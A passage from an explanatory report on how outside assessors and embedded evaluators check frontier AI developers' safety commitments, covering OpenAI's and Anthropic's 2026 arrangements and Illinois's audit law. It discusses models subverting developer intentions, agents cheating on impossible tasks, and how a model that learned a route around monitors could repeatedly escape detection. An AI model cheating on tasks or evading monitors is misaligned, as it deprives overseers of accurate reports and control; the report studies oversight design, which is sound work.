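The reviewer then needs a method of judging compliance. The simplest is to grade each promise as written in the framework. The result is easy for readers to understand, but two reviewers may grade a vague promise differently. "Solicit internal and external feedback", for instance, could mean one email or a month of consultation.

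The second method translates each promise into controls that a reviewer can mark as implemented or not. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a safety case accurate after release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. The controls could include naming two people to monitor it, reviewing threats every quarter, and holding a meeting after each release. Such controls make the review more repeatable, but the company could hold every meeting while the safety case became badly out of date. The reviewer could then report that the company had implemented its controls, but not that the safety case was accurate. The company may also design the controls itself before the review, and it has a reason to choose ones it already meets.

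In the third method, the reviewer grades each process's maturity on a five-level scale and compares the grade with a target, often the third level. A company that promised to forecast when its models will become dangerous would reach that level by forecasting consistently, considering unexpected abilities, and using the forecasts in its decisions. This method suits a promise to keep improving better than a promise that something will always happen, because a monitoring process could reach its target level and still miss three agents.

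Homewood and colleagues also describe packages of these choices. In the "minimalist" package, a large accounting firm reads structural sources and grades the framework as written, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the "comprehensive" package, accountants and AI experts use all four tiers and a detailed set of controls, and the public gets a summary report. Both companies could truthfully say that a third party had reviewed their compliance, but after the minimalist review the public would learn almost nothing from that statement about whether the company had complied.

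### Designs for assessment from inside the company

An embedded assessment gives evaluators access comparable to that of employees who do similar work. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, list seven questions that developers and evaluators need to settle beforehand: what to examine, how to gather information, how long to stay, when to come, on what terms, what to publish, and whom to tell about serious concerns.

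Under one proposal, evaluators would examine at least three areas: the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as intended from training to use. Evaluators would test systems directly, talk to staff and read documents, because each source can expose errors in the others. The developer would grant any further request from evaluators unless it gave them a specific reason for refusing. The evaluators could then judge whether the reason holds and tell readers accurately what they could not check.

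GovAI's researchers prefer that evaluators be present continuously rather than visit repeatedly, because developers change their systems often. They warn that evaluators who share an office with the company's staff for years may become too lenient, and suggest that colleagues based elsewhere review the findings. Under their proposal, evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and the developer would publish its response to the recommendations.

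In October 2026, METR published a more specific proposal for assessing whether a developer's models are aligned, meaning that they act as their developers intend. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wants to find out how bad the plausible outcomes from a developer's agents could be. Outside researchers would run their own experiments, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code. An assessor can learn from transcripts that agents cheated on impossible tasks, but would need an experiment, such as retraining a model without those tasks, to find out whether the tasks caused the cheating.

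Apollo Research works claim by claim. In its assessment of OpenAI, it will examine four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

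This design makes it harder to slip from a narrow finding to a broad one, because each claim can receive its own conclusion and list of gaps. But if Apollo searches mainly through behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged, its answer to the third claim depends on the fourth. If the monitors catch 80 per cent of attempts, five unrelated attempts would all escape only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But a model that had learned one way around the monitors could escape all five times, so a clean record would be very weak evidence that it had made no attempts.

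### What OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to

In September 2026, both companies' chief executives promised embedded evaluators. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The next table compares GovAI's recommendations to OpenAI's terms for Apollo and Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture.

| Question | GovAI's recommendation | Apollo at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic |
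|---|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Agent monitoring, limits on agents, and alignment | Four claims about subversion | Models, their safeguards and their alignment |
| Information | Systems, staff and documents, as for comparable employees | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Access "comparable to an employee's" |
| Length | Continuous | Four months, with a team of six | Investment planned over five years; many details open in September |
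| Terms | Evaluators keep editorial control and have no significant commercial ties to the developer | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Anthropic pays Accenture directly |
| Publication | A detailed report at least every quarter | Two reports, with possible redactions | No settled standard for reporting |

Apollo's reports will state which questions it could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule on attesting to what employees say also applies.

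The other three organisations have different tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a program scores the model's output. Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse them during training and help debug them.

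OpenAI acknowledged, in a footnote found by Mother Jones, that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. An agreed scope can be narrow without being misleading, but METR will need to state this limit more prominently when it gives its conclusion.

Goodfire's work is meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though the company will also publish findings. If Goodfire helps to fix a training run and then reports that the run went well, it is partly judging its own work. Its findings could still be useful, but somebody else should check whether the fix worked.

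Anthropic promised broader access than OpenAI granted, but to a less independent assessor, Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators will be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. They were already business partners. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that they had agreed the year before to train 30,000 people on Anthropic's Claude, and that Accenture sells a security product that runs on Claude.

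On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published minimum conditions for independent evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that under these conditions, developers should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make its payment depend on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, and METR would use its own funding for any part it takes. Critics also question METR's independence because of its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff, while METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives.

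In 2025, Homewood and colleagues rated consulting firms, of which they gave Accenture as an example, low on both AI expertise and experience of compliance reviews. That rating may be unfair to Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, which leads the work in its partnership with Anthropic. The partnership is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, and Anthropic later made a separate agreement with METR.

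Wide access and independence guard against different errors. An independent assessor with little access may miss a violation, while one who sees everything but depends on the developer's business may find it and understate it. Readers can partly correct for limited access if the report lists what the assessor could not see. They can do much less to correct for an assessor's dependence on the developer, as the pollution audits in Gujarat showed.

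### Approved interviewees and missing messages

OpenAI's critics compared its terms with the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

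Von Arx's other main objection was that nobody would have access to Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message each other. "Imagine being an 'employee'", she said, and being allowed to discuss company information only with approved coworkers and without Slack. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, added that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams too.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and can obtain statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

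The reply about interviews answers part of the objection, because the list is not a serious obstacle if OpenAI usually agrees to such requests. Apollo could help readers judge whether it does by reporting, for example, that it asked to interview 14 people who were not on the list and that OpenAI agreed to 11. But the right to ask doesn't help employees who want to speak without OpenAI knowing. They may have the most important evidence, and they are likely to stay silent under these terms.

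Without access to Slack, Apollo would have a much weaker basis for concluding that staff followed the safety framework under deadline pressure. A researcher interviewed in December may misremember why the team shortened a test in June. Messages from June would show what people wrote at the time, before they expected an assessor to read it. Apollo's conclusions about how models behave are affected much less, because it can still examine models, training data and monitors.

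OpenAI's approval of team members is easier to defend. Governments have to consent to individual nuclear inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets, and few people think this makes the IAEA's findings worthless. Approval would become a problem if OpenAI rejected people for their past criticism, so the organisations should disclose any rejections.

The assessments could be useful even if the terms break Altman's promise. thezvi welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but says that it does not meet the promise. That seems right, since an ordinary employee can message a colleague without asking permission. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which calls for independent assessments of safety controls.

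### When secrecy justifies narrower access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about access. An evaluator who understands the monitoring system knows how to avoid it, and one who has watched a training run could take valuable knowledge to a competitor. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. The count shows that the risk is real, but not how many of those third parties were reviewers or how many reviews caused no incident.

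Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's laptops in a locked room on its premises, so the developer does not need to send credentials or data over the internet. Charnock and colleagues cite a precedent from American patent cases, where the opposing side can inspect a company's source code on secured computers. Nobody may remove copies, and every inspection is logged. If companies can show their code to the other side in a lawsuit, trade secrets are usually a better reason to control where and how an assessor looks than to refuse access.

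Security measures can also damage an assessment. GovAI's researchers suggest that developers log what evaluators do and screen material before it leaves the building. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that stop the developer from observing the auditors' tests, so that it cannot prepare for the next ones. The two proposals conflict, because a developer with a full log of an evaluator's searches can work out what the evaluator suspects. To resolve this, a separate security team could hold the log and open it only if there is evidence of a leak.

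Some reasons for narrow access are legal. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, so a company's lawyers may worry about anything an assessor writes down. OpenAI has particular reason to worry, since ITPro reports that California sued it in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Legal risk is a weaker reason to withhold Slack messages, because a court could probably demand those from OpenAI anyway. The main new risk from sharing them is that a court could also demand the assessor's notes.

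Slack contains private and irrelevant material, and Homewood and colleagues rate operational messages as more confidential than staff interviews. Staff may also move their conversations elsewhere if they know that an assessor can read a channel. A developer could still let assessors choose search terms and dates, have a lawyer remove private messages from the results, and tell the assessors how many were removed so that they can report the number.

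Charnock and colleagues note that the tasks used in training are sensitive mainly in bulk, so a developer can show an assessor a random sample without revealing much sensitive information. If none of 100 randomly chosen tasks rewards deception, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 per cent for the share of all tasks that do. For a developer with 10,000 tasks, up to 300 could still reward it. The assessor can therefore claim that such tasks are uncommon, but would need much more access to claim that there are none.

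How much a developer's refusal to give access matters therefore depends on the claim being checked. Without the training code, an assessor can still check whether analysts read alerts on time, but can hardly check whether training encouraged deception.

### Statutory audits in Illinois from 2028

All the agreements described so far are voluntary. Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 315 on 29 May 2026, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the bill as closely aligned with laws in California and New York, apart from the audits. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

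Section 10(d) of the act, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires an annual "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Section 10 also requires the developer to publish a safety framework, which under section 10(a)(5) must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. The auditor therefore checks whether the developer met its legal duties, and the clause does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough. A developer whose use of third parties is weak could still satisfy section 10(a)(5) by describing that use accurately.

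Skadden, a law firm, describes an audit of compliance with the act's obligations and an assessment of the developer's internal compliance controls. "The act's obligations" is broader than "this Section", because the act contains other duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. An auditor should therefore name the provisions the report covers instead of writing that the developer "complies with Illinois law".

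According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the act also regulates the auditor's access, the reporting of results, record retention, and publication. It requires large developers to implement their frameworks as well as publish them. Internal records are therefore important to the audit, because an auditor with only public documents could check publication but not implementation. The developer hires the auditor, so the law still leaves some of the incentive that distorted the pollution audits in Gujarat.

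Other laws require less outside checking of compliance. California requires developers to send a state office summaries of their own assessments of the risk from internal AI use, normally every three months. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Those tests can show what a model does, but not whether the company kept its other promises.

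### One sentence at three levels of access

Return to the developer with four promises, and suppose an assessor's draft says, "The developer complies with its safety framework." The sentence covers every promise for an unlimited period, and readers cannot tell what the assessor saw. With public documents alone, the assessor could replace it with this:

"The developer announced four models between March and June and published the risk report that its framework requires for each. We did not check whether the reports are accurate or whether the developer kept its other promises."

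Now suppose the assessor had three weeks with one unreleased model and a version without safeguards:

"In three weeks of testing, we found no cyberattack ability above the framework's danger threshold in the version we received on 4 May. The developer says it released the same version. We did not assess its other models or its monitoring of internal agents."

Finally, suppose the assessor spent March to June inside the company, with internal records and approved interviewees but no access to staff messages:

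"The developer tested all four models on its release list before releasing them, and published a report for each. None crossed the developer's danger threshold, so its promise about safeguards did not apply. The developer monitored 47 of its 50 listed internal deployments, so it did not keep its promise to monitor every agent. We could not determine whether the list is complete. We interviewed only staff whom the developer had approved, and we could not read internal messages."

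Only the last version reports a violation. The three unmonitored deployments could have existed in the other two cases too, but the assessor could not have found them.
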